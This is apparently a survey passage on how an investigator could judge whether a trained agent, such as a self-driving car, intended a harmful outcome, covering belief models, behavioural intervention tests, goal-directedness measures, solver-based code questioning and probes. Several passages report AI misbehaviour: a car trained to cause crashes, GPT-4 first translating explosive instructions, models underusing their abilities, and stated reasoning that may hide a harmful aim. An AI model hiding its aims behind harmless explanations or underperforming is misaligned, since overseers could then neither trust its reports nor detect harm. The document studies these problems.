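To use these figures, the investigator needs a record of what the sensor reported, not just of positions and speeds. The score now depends on the belief state, which depends on the whole history of observations.

The computation also becomes much harder. Each further report of running multiplies the odds of a runner by nine, so repeated reports raise the belief to 0.69, 0.95, 0.995 and so on without repeating a value. A world with two states can thus produce infinitely many belief states. One can treat these as the states of a new, fully observable model, called the belief MDP, but ordinary algorithms cannot list them all. Ten reports can lead to 11 different beliefs if the pedestrian never changes pace, and up to 1,024 if the pace may change between reports, because the order of the reports then matters too.

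Volk and colleagues point out that verifying POMDPs is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches the target set with more than a given probability. In *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies*, Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2024) study a logic for what groups of agents can achieve with limited information. They note that checking it is undecidable even for one agent if strategies may use the whole history, but decidable if strategies depend only on the current observation. The problem is then PSPACE-complete for the full logic with deterministic strategies, and takes at most exponential time for a simpler version with random choices.

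Policies without memory are a poor standard of comparison, though. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example with two states that look alike but require different actions. A deterministic policy without memory takes the same action in both and never reaches the goal, whereas a policy that chooses at random reaches it with certainty. A real car may remember a pedestrian who has just walked behind a truck. If the comparison policies cannot, the car's quotient may fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

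Undecidability matters less for accidents than it might seem, because it depends on runs of unlimited length. Within a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can in theory examine every history, because there are only finitely many. In the car study, the car needs 12 steps to cover the street. With three actions and two possible sensor reports per step, that gives about 2.2 billion histories.

Published bounds on running time are also discouraging. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) considers models in which every step has some chance of revealing the exact state. It gives an exponential-time algorithm that approximates belief reachability (reachability defined on belief states) within a fixed number of steps. For ten states, ten steps, three actions, two observations and an error of 0.01, the bound is about 6 × 10³⁹ operations, ignoring constant factors.

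Practical tools explore part of the belief MDP and compute bounds, sometimes with very good results. When Volk and colleagues hid the state of the trees from the players in their board game, only 546 different observations were left, but the highest probability of winning stayed the same because players can keep track of the fruit themselves. In a variant where someone secretly steals fruit before the game begins, the highest probability was 0.660 for players who cannot see the trees and 0.666 for players who can. Checking the POMDP took significantly longer than checking the MDP, although the tutorial gives no times. An error of 0.006 in a maximum in the intention method would shift the quotient by about 0.01 at an agency of 0.5, so the POMDP would hardly be worth the effort in a case like this.

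The lowest probability of a collision is harder to compute reliably. According to *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026), Storm explores belief states up to a limit and estimates the rest using policies for the fully observable model. The paper reports that Storm often performs poorly on safety objectives, because the policy it uses beyond the limit may not be safe. Minimizing the probability of a collision is a safety objective, and if the computed minimum is too high, a car looks more careful than it is. The probability under the agent's own policy is easier to compute because that policy is fixed, so there is no need to search for one.

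A POMDP can represent an agent that lacks information, but not one that is mistaken, because its belief states start from the true share of runners and use the true accuracy of the sensor. For example, a car might always read a 30 sign as 80 and an 80 sign as 30. The comparison policies in the POMDP use the sensor's true behaviour, so they can treat a reading of 80 as proof that the limit is 30 and obey every sign. The faulty car speeds in every 30 zone and still has a quotient of 1 there.

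The analyst can represent a mistaken belief only by adding a second model with the wrong numbers. For example, a car might act as if just one pedestrian in a hundred were a runner. Even after a report of running, it gives a probability of only 0.08 that the pedestrian is a runner, so it brakes for everyone and hits the pedestrian with probability 0.3. Its quotient is 0.10 in the true POMDP and 0 in the second model, but to build the second model, someone has to know that the car assumes one in a hundred.

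### Beliefs written into the program

The designer of a BDI program writes the agent's beliefs into it. *Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) shows how to check such programs when actions can fail. Each program has a belief base, which lists the statements the agent treats as true, and a library of plans. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it and the beliefs it requires. Archibald and colleagues add probabilities for the outcomes of actions and for the agent's choices, generate all possible runs, and use the model checker PRISM to compute how likely an intention is to succeed.

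Their example is a robot that must wrap products before they get too warm, using either a cheap wrapping that sometimes breaks or a premium one. How the robot chose its next intention affected its success much more than how it chose between plans. The beliefs are extra variables in the state, so the algorithms stay the same, but each yes-or-no belief can double the size of the model. However, the checker starts from intentions written in the program and computes whether they succeed, while an investigator with a trained car has to work out the intention from what happened.

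Beliefs about other agents' minds are harder to handle. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, developed a logic for statements such as "Alice believes with probability at least 0.9 that Bob will complete the task". In their introductory example, Alice can invest her 10 dollars with Bob, who has 5. Bob can turn the 15 dollars into 40 and then either share the money equally or keep it all. If Alice cares only about money, she should invest when she thinks the probability that Bob will share is above one half. Her estimate depends on what she believes about Bob's goals and intentions.

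In this logic, mental states can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the checker has to work on an infinite branching structure. Huang and colleagues prove that the general model-checking problem is undecidable, but they identify restricted versions that are decidable, some of them tractable. The modeller must also supply each agent's possible goals and intentions, along with probabilities for how other agents expect it to choose among them. In an accident inquiry, the two sides would disagree about those same goals and intentions.

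*Probabilistic Temporal Logic for Reasoning about Bounded Policies* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2023) keeps its logic decidable by limiting how many steps ahead a policy can specify. A finite MDP has only finitely many policies of a given length, even if they use memory. Checking a formula on a given MDP is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm using at most doubly exponential memory can decide whether some MDP satisfies a formula.

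In *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2024) build on an extension of this logic. They express beliefs as statements about the environment that hold however the agent acts, and intentions as statements about the course of events. A set of beliefs and an intention are coherent at level *θ* if, in at least one model that fits the beliefs, some policy achieves the intention with probability greater than *θ*. An algorithm can decide whether they are coherent.

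In their example, Theo has 5 dollars and wants to attend a concert. He believes that going to the ticket office will get him in with probability at least 0.9, but this costs all his money. If he stays at home, he might receive a free ticket, with probability at most 0.01. If he also intends to buy a 5-dollar drink, the two intentions together are coherent at level 0, because he might get the free ticket, but not at level 0.05. If he then hears that the band has become famous and the concert is probably sold out, even the intention to attend is no longer coherent at level 0.05.

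This test would clear the car whose detector never registers pedestrians. The car's believed model gives a hit probability 0 under every policy, so an intention to hit someone is incoherent at any level. For the car with crossed controls, the same intention is coherent, so that car remains under suspicion. But the choice of *θ* causes problems. An assassin who fires from far away and expects to hit with probability 0.02 has an incoherent intention at level 0.05, although the law would treat a resulting death as intended. At level 0, almost any intention is coherent if the intended outcome is possible. Coherence can therefore rule out an intention, but cannot show that the agent has it.

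These logics take the beliefs as given, but a neural network trained to map sensor data to actions has no list of statements for an analyst to copy. An analyst who writes "the crosswalk is empty" into a belief base for the network is making a hypothesis about the network, which needs evidence.

A designer can avoid this by building the belief base first and training the agent to act on it. Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an agent that must cross a grid without entering a monster's square. The agent records whether each square it visits smells of the monster, and a model checker works out what follows from these records. The agent learns its policy on the belief base, and a rule blocks any action that the agent cannot infer to be safe.

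The framework of Engesser and colleagues keeps the belief base separate from the true state, so the agent can hold false beliefs. They show that the general checking problem is PSPACE-complete and that a restricted form is easier. For a car built this way, an investigator could look up whether the belief base contained a pedestrian. But the beliefs are statements without probabilities, which suit a stationary monster better than a pedestrian who might step out. The approach also can't help with a car already trained without a belief base.

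### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

For such a car, the remaining option is to infer the believed model from its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, we can approximate the transition probabilities of an agent's environment from its choices. Their procedure needs only the agent's policy, not its weights, but we must be able to give the agent many different goals.

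Suppose we want to know the probability that braking at "fast" hits the pedestrian, which is 0.3. We ask the agent to reach "fast" and brake there ten times, with either at most *r* hits or more than *r* hits. The agent has to commit to one of these outcomes with its first action, so this action shows which it considers more likely.

If the true probability of a hit is 0.3, the probability of at most two hits in ten attempts is 0.38, and of at most three, 0.65. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most *r*" from 3 onwards. Dividing the switching point by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 3/10.

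The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can observe the full state and get from any state to any other. The agent must be deterministic. For every goal with up to *n* stages, its probability of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. The recovered probability then differs from the true probability *P* by at most

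√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For *P* = 0.3, the bound has these values:

| Stages *n* | *δ* = 0 | *δ* = 0.1 | *δ* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.029 |

The precision that the theorem guarantees depends more on how long the agent's goals are than on near-perfect performance. In the two-stage example, an error of 0.07 in the effect of late braking shifts the quotient at "far" by roughly 0.07, which would often be tolerable. But the theorem guarantees that precision only for agents that can handle goals with about a hundred stages.

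The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent with *n* = 100 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability. An agent can meet the theorem's conditions even if its policy ignores the small chance that a child runs out from behind a bus. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is only good at goals for the next step.

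They tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but performed well on average. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The crosswalk model does not meet the conditions as it stands, because a collision ends the run and the car can never get back to "fast". The test would need a simulator that puts the car back on the road after each collision. The agent would also have to accept goals that involve hitting people. A car that only takes a destination can't receive such a goal, and a language model might refuse it. In either case, the agent's behaviour would give no information about the probability of a hit.

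With 100 attempts per goal, bisection finds a perfect agent's switching point in seven questions. The 400,000 transitions in the car study would then take about 2.8 million questions, which is manageable for software.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that *δ* is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options reaches at least half the best possible probability without revealing anything. The error bound is somewhat larger than for deterministic agents. He also showed that, for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the range of tasks the agent has to master.

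He also proved that the result holds for agents that cannot see the full state, even if all states look the same to them. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states. Since there is no time limit, an agent that sees nothing can make the right first choice and then move at random until it has visited the required state often enough, though it may never detect that it has succeeded. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without its choices revealing the true probabilities, and Cifuentes leaves open how much could then be recovered. A real car's goals may well refer only to observations, for example if its training rewarded it for what its sensors registered.

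### Is the recovered model a belief?

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. They make no claim about what the agent knows.

A further problem for an accident inquiry is that the theorem recovers the true probabilities, because it assumes an agent that succeeds in the real environment. The investigator needs the believed model when it may differ from the true one. But an agent with badly mistaken beliefs about the relevant probabilities would usually fail at some of the goals, so the theorem would usually not apply to it. If an agent does meet the conditions with a small *δ* and long goals, its recovered model will be close to the environment model, and the second quotient will add little.

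The paper addresses this with a variant that assumes the agent performs well according to its own model, whether or not that model is correct. The same procedure then returns that model, with the same error bound. In the test with ten attempts, an agent that believes braking hits with probability 0.5 would switch at 5 instead of 3, and the procedure would return 0.5.

Measuring how often the agent succeeds can test the original assumption but not the new one, because success in a model that exists only for the agent leaves no record. The new assumption also depends on the agent pursuing the goals it was given.

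### One policy, many pairs of beliefs and goals

Suppose an agent knows the true probability of 0.3 but values success with "more than *r*" hits ten times as highly as success with "at most *r*". With *r* = 4, the first option succeeds with probability 0.15 and the second with 0.85, so the agent still chooses the first. With *r* = 5, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95, and it switches to the second. It therefore makes the same choices in this test as the agent that believes the probability is 0.5. The investigator wants to know whether an agent has a false belief or a preference for collisions, and these choices don't reveal which.

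A longer test can distinguish these two agents. With 100 attempts, the agent with the false belief switches at 50, while the one that prefers hits switches at about 36, because a fixed preference matters less as the two probabilities move further apart. But this works only if the preference is fixed, since an agent whose preference for hits grows with the number of attempts can also switch at 50.

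Richens and colleagues describe how any two of an agent's policy, goal and world model can be used to find the third. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal, usually as a reward function, from a policy and a world model. Their own procedure infers the world model from a policy and a goal. But when a trained car's purpose is in dispute, the investigator has only the policy. It would be circular to assume a harmless goal in order to recover the car's beliefs, and then use those beliefs to show that the goal was harmless.

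Even with two items, one policy is usually not enough. Inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward function only from optimal policies in several environments, and the world-model procedure likewise needs the agent's choices for several goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue against choosing the simplest pair of beliefs and goals that fits the behaviour in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). In the crosswalk example, "it wants to do exactly what it does" explains any policy perfectly, whatever the agent believes, and is very short once the policy is available. An agent with no preferences at all is just as compatible with every policy. Neither explanation helps a court, and excluding them requires assumptions about what agents normally want, which behaviour alone does not provide.

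Classical decision theory derives beliefs and goals together. Savage's theorem assigns a unique set of probabilities and a utility function to anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality. But the theorem requires a ranking of all possible actions, and a policy shows only the action the agent chose. Most current AI systems also do not satisfy the axioms. Richens and colleagues add that one may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts purely at random. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the agent has learned anything about its environment.

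A less ambitious aim is to bound the agent's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives inequalities for an agent's beliefs from quantities that one can in principle estimate from its behaviour, assuming that some causal world model can represent that behaviour. Several world models usually fit the data, and they may lead to different actions in new situations. For the intention method, the bounds could serve as the ranges in an interval MDP and give a range for the believed quotient, though perhaps a wide one.

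Machine learning can also estimate an agent's beliefs if there are examples to learn from. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a network that observed simulated agents and learned to predict their behaviour, including actions based on false beliefs. To get it to output beliefs as well, the researchers trained it on beliefs that the agents themselves reported. The network easily distinguished blind agents from agents that saw a 3 × 3 area around them, but hardly distinguished those with a 7 × 7 view from those with a 9 × 9 view, because their past behaviour was so similar. The researchers also had difficulty extracting beliefs that have no immediate effect on behaviour. An investigator would need a comparable collection of cars with known beliefs, and the car under investigation would have to resemble them.

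Looking inside the agent could help when its behaviour doesn't show what it believes. Researchers train small programs called probes to read facts about the world, such as the positions on a game board, from a network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues note that this may reveal knowledge their own procedure can miss because the agent plans too badly to use it. But even when a probe succeeds, there is some doubt about whether the agent held the information or the probe learned to construct it during training.

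The most practical way to avoid this circularity may be to test the agent on goals that nobody disputes. For example, the manufacturer could have the car stop at a line in a simulator, at many speeds and on many surfaces, and infer from when it starts to brake what braking performance the policy assumes. The investigator could then use that figure in the believed model for the accident. This works only if the car relies on the same figure in both situations. A trained policy may not contain a single estimate of its braking distance, and it may brake early for lines and late for people just because its training data contained many lines and few people.

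## Can intention be assessed without an explicit environment model?

Computing the intention quotient requires a complete list of transition probabilities. Several other methods don't need this list, but most of these methods still need the same kind of knowledge, which they get from a simulator, the agent or the investigator's judgement.

### Guaranteeing the outcome by other means

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention depends on what the agent believes and values, which an outsider cannot check directly. They therefore add a test that uses only behaviour. The investigator arranges for the outcome to happen whatever the agent does. If the agent then changes its policy, it intended the outcome.

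A car in a hurry and a car that wants a collision both see the pedestrian and coast all the way to the crosswalk, so they have the same quotient. To tell them apart, each can be run in a simulator where a second vehicle hits the pedestrian whenever coasting would have. The hurried car keeps coasting, since braking would still make it late. The other car no longer has a reason to coast, and if it starts to brake, the test classifies it as having intended the collision.

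The agent need not brake, though, because both actions are now equally good for it. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their belief-based definition under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it maximises its expected utility under every change to the environment, and it must depart from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

A car trained by reinforcement learning may meet neither condition. If its training never included a second vehicle of this kind, it will probably coast as before, and the test will wrongly clear it. The car with crossed controls is not robustly optimal either, since it brakes when it is trying to coast. Robust optimality in effect assumes that the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct, so the test does not solve the problem of false beliefs.

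If a car values both a collision and an early arrival, guaranteeing only the collision will not make it brake. The investigator must therefore find the smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee changes the policy. Ten candidate outcomes have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking every set is infeasible in practice.

They applied the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it intended to get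 the coin. On ordinary levels, both agents run to the right and collect the coin, so a quotient calculated there could hardly distinguish them.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by adding to the prompt a sentence that made the outcome certain. They counted any change in the meaning of the reply as a change of policy.

| Situation | Outcome fixed in the prompt | What GPT-4 did | Result |
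| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User suspects a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on the way | Recommended aspirin; before, it had told the user to call for help and not to self-treat | Getting the user to seek help was intended |
| GPT-4 has the goal of making the user say "banana" | User says "banana" | Stopped hinting at bananas | Intended |
| Same goal | User says "apple" | Kept hinting at bananas | "Apple" was not intended |
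| User asks for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | User already knows how to make C-4 | Refused; before, it had translated them | Teaching the user to make C-4 was intended |

Ward and colleagues doubt the last result. GPT-4 may have acted on a false belief at first, because it didn't connect the French text with explosives until the added sentence named them. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence changed more than the outcome it was supposed to fix. An intervention in a causal model changes only one variable, but a sentence in a prompt can also change what the language model notices and how it interprets the request.

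The test requires a causal graph showing which of the relevant variables affect which others, but no transition probabilities or utility function. Ward and colleagues assume that the agent and the observer share this graph. The investigator must also be able to intervene in the environment, which is the prompt for GPT-4 and the game for CoinRun. For a road accident, the environment would have to be a simulator that includes a model of pedestrian behaviour.

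### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system if this helps us predict what it does. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

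In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it −1. For each level of success the mouse could have, one takes the most random policy that achieves it. These policies choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility of the action). At *β* = 0 both actions are equally likely, and the better action becomes more likely as *β* grows.

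The policy that predicts this mouse best has *β* = ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8 of going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actions is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two actions.

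In an MDP, a variant of value iteration calculates these policies for a given *β*. The algorithm raises *β* if the agent earns more utility than the calculated policy and lowers *β* if the agent earns less. At the best *β*, the agent and the policy earn the same utility. If the goal is unknown, the investigator can train a small neural network to assign a utility to each state, adjusting its weights together with *β* to predict the agent as well as possible. This search may stop at a local optimum, so the result is a lower bound.

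With a hit worth 1 and everything else 0, the measure gives the following scores in the two-stage crosswalk example.

| Car | Quotient at "far" | Goal-directedness towards a hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coasts everywhere | 1 | 1.39 |
| Tosses a coin at each decision | 0.43 | 0 |
| Coasts, but brakes at "fast" | 0.375 | 0.01 |
| Brakes everywhere | 0 | 1.39 |

The quotient is 0 for the most careful policy, while goal-directedness is 0 for the random driver and equally high for a car that does everything to hit someone and one that does everything to avoid it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the second kind could be given a negative sign. This difference makes a middling quotient easier to interpret. The car that brakes only at "fast" has a quotient of 0.375, but neither the goal of hitting someone nor the goal of avoiding it predicts its actions much better than chance, so it would be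 misleading to read the quotient as a weak aim.

However, goal-directedness does not measure how much the agent can influence the outcome, as agency does. If coasting at "fast" hit the pedestrian with probability 0.301 and braking with probability 0.300, a car that always coasted there would still get the full 0.69 for that decision alone. The intention method would withhold a verdict in this case because agency is so low. The goal-directedness score drops to zero only when the agent has no influence at all.

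The measure also cannot distinguish the car whose goal is a collision from the one whose goal is to arrive early. Both coast everywhere, and "hit the pedestrian" and "arrive early" each predict this perfectly. A related theorem in the paper shows that if all of an agent's influence on an outcome passes through certain intermediate events, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards those events as towards the outcome. An investigator of a staged crash can therefore end the model at the collision and leave out the insurance payment, but the score won't show whether the collision was a means or an end.

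MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4 by 10 grid, where the agent must walk along a cliff to a goal while wind pushes it towards the edge with probability 0.3. When they made a good policy choose randomly more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for that goal fell too, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score with an unknown goal stayed high, because the policy still headed for the nearest goal squares and assuming a narrower goal predicted that behaviour well.

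The algorithms do not need an explicit causal model, but they need to run various policies in the environment and record the results. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can calculate the score from recorded behaviour alone. A simulator would again have to replace the environment model.

Measured goal-directedness also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so we would learn very little by measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in the definition by MacDermott and colleagues, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal states.

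### How hard does a language model try?

An agent that falls short of a goal may lack the ability to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort with a ratio much like the intention quotient:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

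The top of this scale is the best this particular agent could do, not the best any policy could do. To estimate it, Everitt and colleagues split a task into parts, test the agent on each part separately, and simulate how well an agent with those abilities would do on the whole task.

In one task, the language model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 centimetres high, and it can measure them as often as it likes, with a random error of about 10 per cent. If there are five blocks to choose from, a random pair is 15 centimetres high on average and the best pair 17.5. Suppose that when a language model only has to measure the blocks, its measurements are accurate enough to reach 17.3 centimetres, but the towers it builds average 16.8. Its goal-directedness is then (16.8 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.78.

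In early 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, although they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but they were still far below the level its abilities allowed.

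This scale would help with a badly trained car that aims at pedestrians. The car's quotient is below 1 because other policies could hit them more often, but it would score 1 when measured against its own abilities. But to find out how good the car is at hitting people, the investigator would have to give it that task separately and rely on it to try. The method only measures effort towards a goal set by the experimenter, and Everitt and colleagues do not assess goals that an agent acquired in training.

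Goals other than the one being tested can affect the results. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the open language model GPT-OSS-20B had to move through grids to reach a goal square. Some grids had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same grid without a key.

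An investigator who made the key's square the target set would probably find some evidence that the agent intended to reach it, although nobody had asked it to. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The investigator could not tell from any of these scores whether such an association amounts to an intention.

### Questioning the agent's program

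Several of the researchers who developed the intention quotient also worked on a method that uses no environment model. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023), the investigator takes the logged inputs from the decisive moment, changes some of them, and uses the agent's code to find out what it would have decided.

The method answers such questions for whole ranges of inputs at once. It uses symbolic execution, which runs the program with symbols in place of the changed inputs. Whenever the program reaches a condition that could go either way, symbolic execution follows both branches and records what must be true of the inputs on each. This turns the program's decisions into one large logical formula. A solver then searches the range for inputs that satisfy the formula and for which the car stays put. If there are none, this proves that the car would always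 have moved. Otherwise, the solver returns an example in which the car would have stayed. In a separate paper on *soid*, the tool that implements the method, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues describe it as a way to get rigorously proven answers about what an agent did and would have done.

Judson and colleagues' case study is a simulated crash at an intersection. A car without the right of way sees another car signal a right turn and drives into the intersection, but the other car goes straight and they collide. The researchers trained three versions of the first car by reinforcement learning, with the same surrounding code but different rewards. The standard car lost a lot of reward for crashing, the impatient car got rewards only for speed, and the pathological car got most of its reward for causing crashes. All three drove into the intersection in the original situation.

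| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the car move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 seconds |
| Would it have moved whatever the other car was signalling? | No | Yes | Yes | 8 seconds |
| Would it have moved for any signal and any position of the other car within a given range? | No | Yes | No | 166 to 220 seconds |

Together, the answers to the last two questions distinguish the three cars. The standard car's decision depends on the signal, and the impatient car moves in every case. The pathological car ignores the signal at the original position but waits at some other positions. Judson and colleagues had expected such a car to wait at times to lure the other car into its path.

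An investigator can learn more about the car's decisions from these answers than from a trace, including when the car has false beliefs. The logs record the world as the car perceived it, so the investigator can change the perception directly. For the car whose detector never registers pedestrians, the investigator can ask whether it would have braked if the detector had reported one. If so, the fault lies in the detector. Because the method analyses the whole program, it can also find errors in the code around a learned model. In a second case study, the error is that a program passes the wrong data to a correct decision tree and so misjudges a patient's health risk.

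The solver's answers cover the car's decisions but not their consequences. The solver could prove that a car coasts at "fast" wherever the pedestrian is, but not that coasting hits the pedestrian with probability 0.8 and braking with probability 0.3. If the pedestrian is running, as in an earlier example, coasting can be the safer choice, and the same proof would apply to a careful car. Judson and colleagues keep everything outside the car fixed after the decisive moment because they have no model of how it would change.

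The investigator has to supply this knowledge. In the case study, somebody must already know that waiting for another car to pass in front could be part of a plan to hit it. The method still needs a model of the environment, but that model is now implicit in the choice of questions and the interpretation of the answers, where the other side in a dispute may find it harder to inspect than a table of probabilities. The two methods could complement each other, using the solver to establish what the car would do and the model checker to work out how dangerous that is.

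The method also needs the program and logs that both sides trust, and the tool handles only deterministic programs. Even for a small program, letting the other car's position vary over a range took about twenty times as long as letting its signal vary. The formula would be far larger for a car that uses a large neural network to act on camera images.

### Evidence from inside a learned model

An agent based on a language model often writes out its reasoning before it acts. In a variant of the banana game, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write down its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and turned to bananas once the user had said "monkey". The written plan, the behaviour and the test result are consistent, which is stronger evidence of intention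 than the plan alone.

A language model generates its stated reasoning in the same way as the rest of its output, so training or a prompt can change that reasoning without changing what the model does. In one of the runs that Everitt and colleagues describe, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure each several times. It then built towers without doing so, and they were not the best possible. An admission of a harmful aim would justify a closer look, but a harmless explanation doesn't rule one out, especially if the agent was rewarded in training for giving harmless explanations.

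Probes of a network's internal activity do not depend on what the agent writes. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe on GPT-OSS-20B's activity just before it began to reason. The probe predicted whether a given square of the grid contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Applying the probe to every square produces a map of the grid as the agent seems to represent it. The maps were about 70 per cent accurate and rather blurred, with walls often missing, but the estimated positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off.

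They then calculated the best moves on each of these maps and compared them with what the agent did. This is close to computing a quotient in the believed model.

| Grid | Moves that were optimal on the true grid | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 × 7 | 97% | 90% | 48% |
| 11 × 11 | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 15 × 15 | 79% | 79% | 60% |

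Across all grid sizes, about 58 per cent of the agent's mistaken actions would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. An investigator would like to be able to draw the same kind of conclusion about a car that failed to detect a pedestrian.

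However, the agent's moves fitted the true grid at least as well as they fitted the decoded map, so the map is not a complete record of the information the agent acted on. Some mistakes would also match a wrong map by chance, because the agent has only four moves and often more than one is optimal. The fit improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal.

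They also tested whether the agent uses the information that the probe reads. They replaced parts of the agent's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the agent's choice of moves only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing the activity in a single layer at the points where the probe reads had no effect. The probe therefore shows that the information is present where it reads, but not that the information guides the agent's decisions.

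Another probe was used to predict the agent's plan, which is closer to an intention in the sense of a commitment. After the agent had finished reasoning, the probe predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7 per cent of the time, using activity recorded before the reasoning began. This is far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance, but far too low to show where an agent is heading. If a probe could reliably detect, before a car set off, that its network encoded a route into the pedestrian, that would be much stronger evidence of intention than a high quotient.

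All of this still requires an environment model. Arghal and colleagues trained the map probe on thousands of labelled squares from grids whose true contents they knew, and they needed the rules of movement to find the best moves on a decoded map. The prompt also supplied the goal. The probe shows where the agent believes the goal square is, but not that the agent wants to go there.

### What each method needs

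The table lists the largest demonstration of each method in the work described here.

| Method | Model of the environment | Access to the agent | Do beliefs enter? | Largest system shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intention quotient (Cano Córdoba) | Complete MDP with all probabilities | Its policy on the model's states | No | Simulated car, about 120,000 states |
| Behavioural test (Ward and colleagues) | Causal graph, and an environment that allows interventions | Running it under changed conditions | Assumed to be correct | GPT-4 in short conversations |
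| Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MacDermott and colleagues) | An environment in which to run other policies | Its policy or complete records of its runs | Only through what the modeller lets it observe | Grid of 4 × 10 squares |
| Effort relative to ability (Everitt and colleagues) | Simulated tasks that split into parts | Running it on the whole task and on each part | No, but its abilities do | Eight language models, stacking up to five blocks |
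| Solver-based questions (Judson and colleagues) | None, but the investigator must judge the consequences | Its program and logs | Yes, as logged perceptions | Small learned driving program in a simulator |
| Stated reasoning (Ward and colleagues) | None for reading it, some for checking it | Its written reasoning | Only as the agent states them | GPT-4 in a word game |
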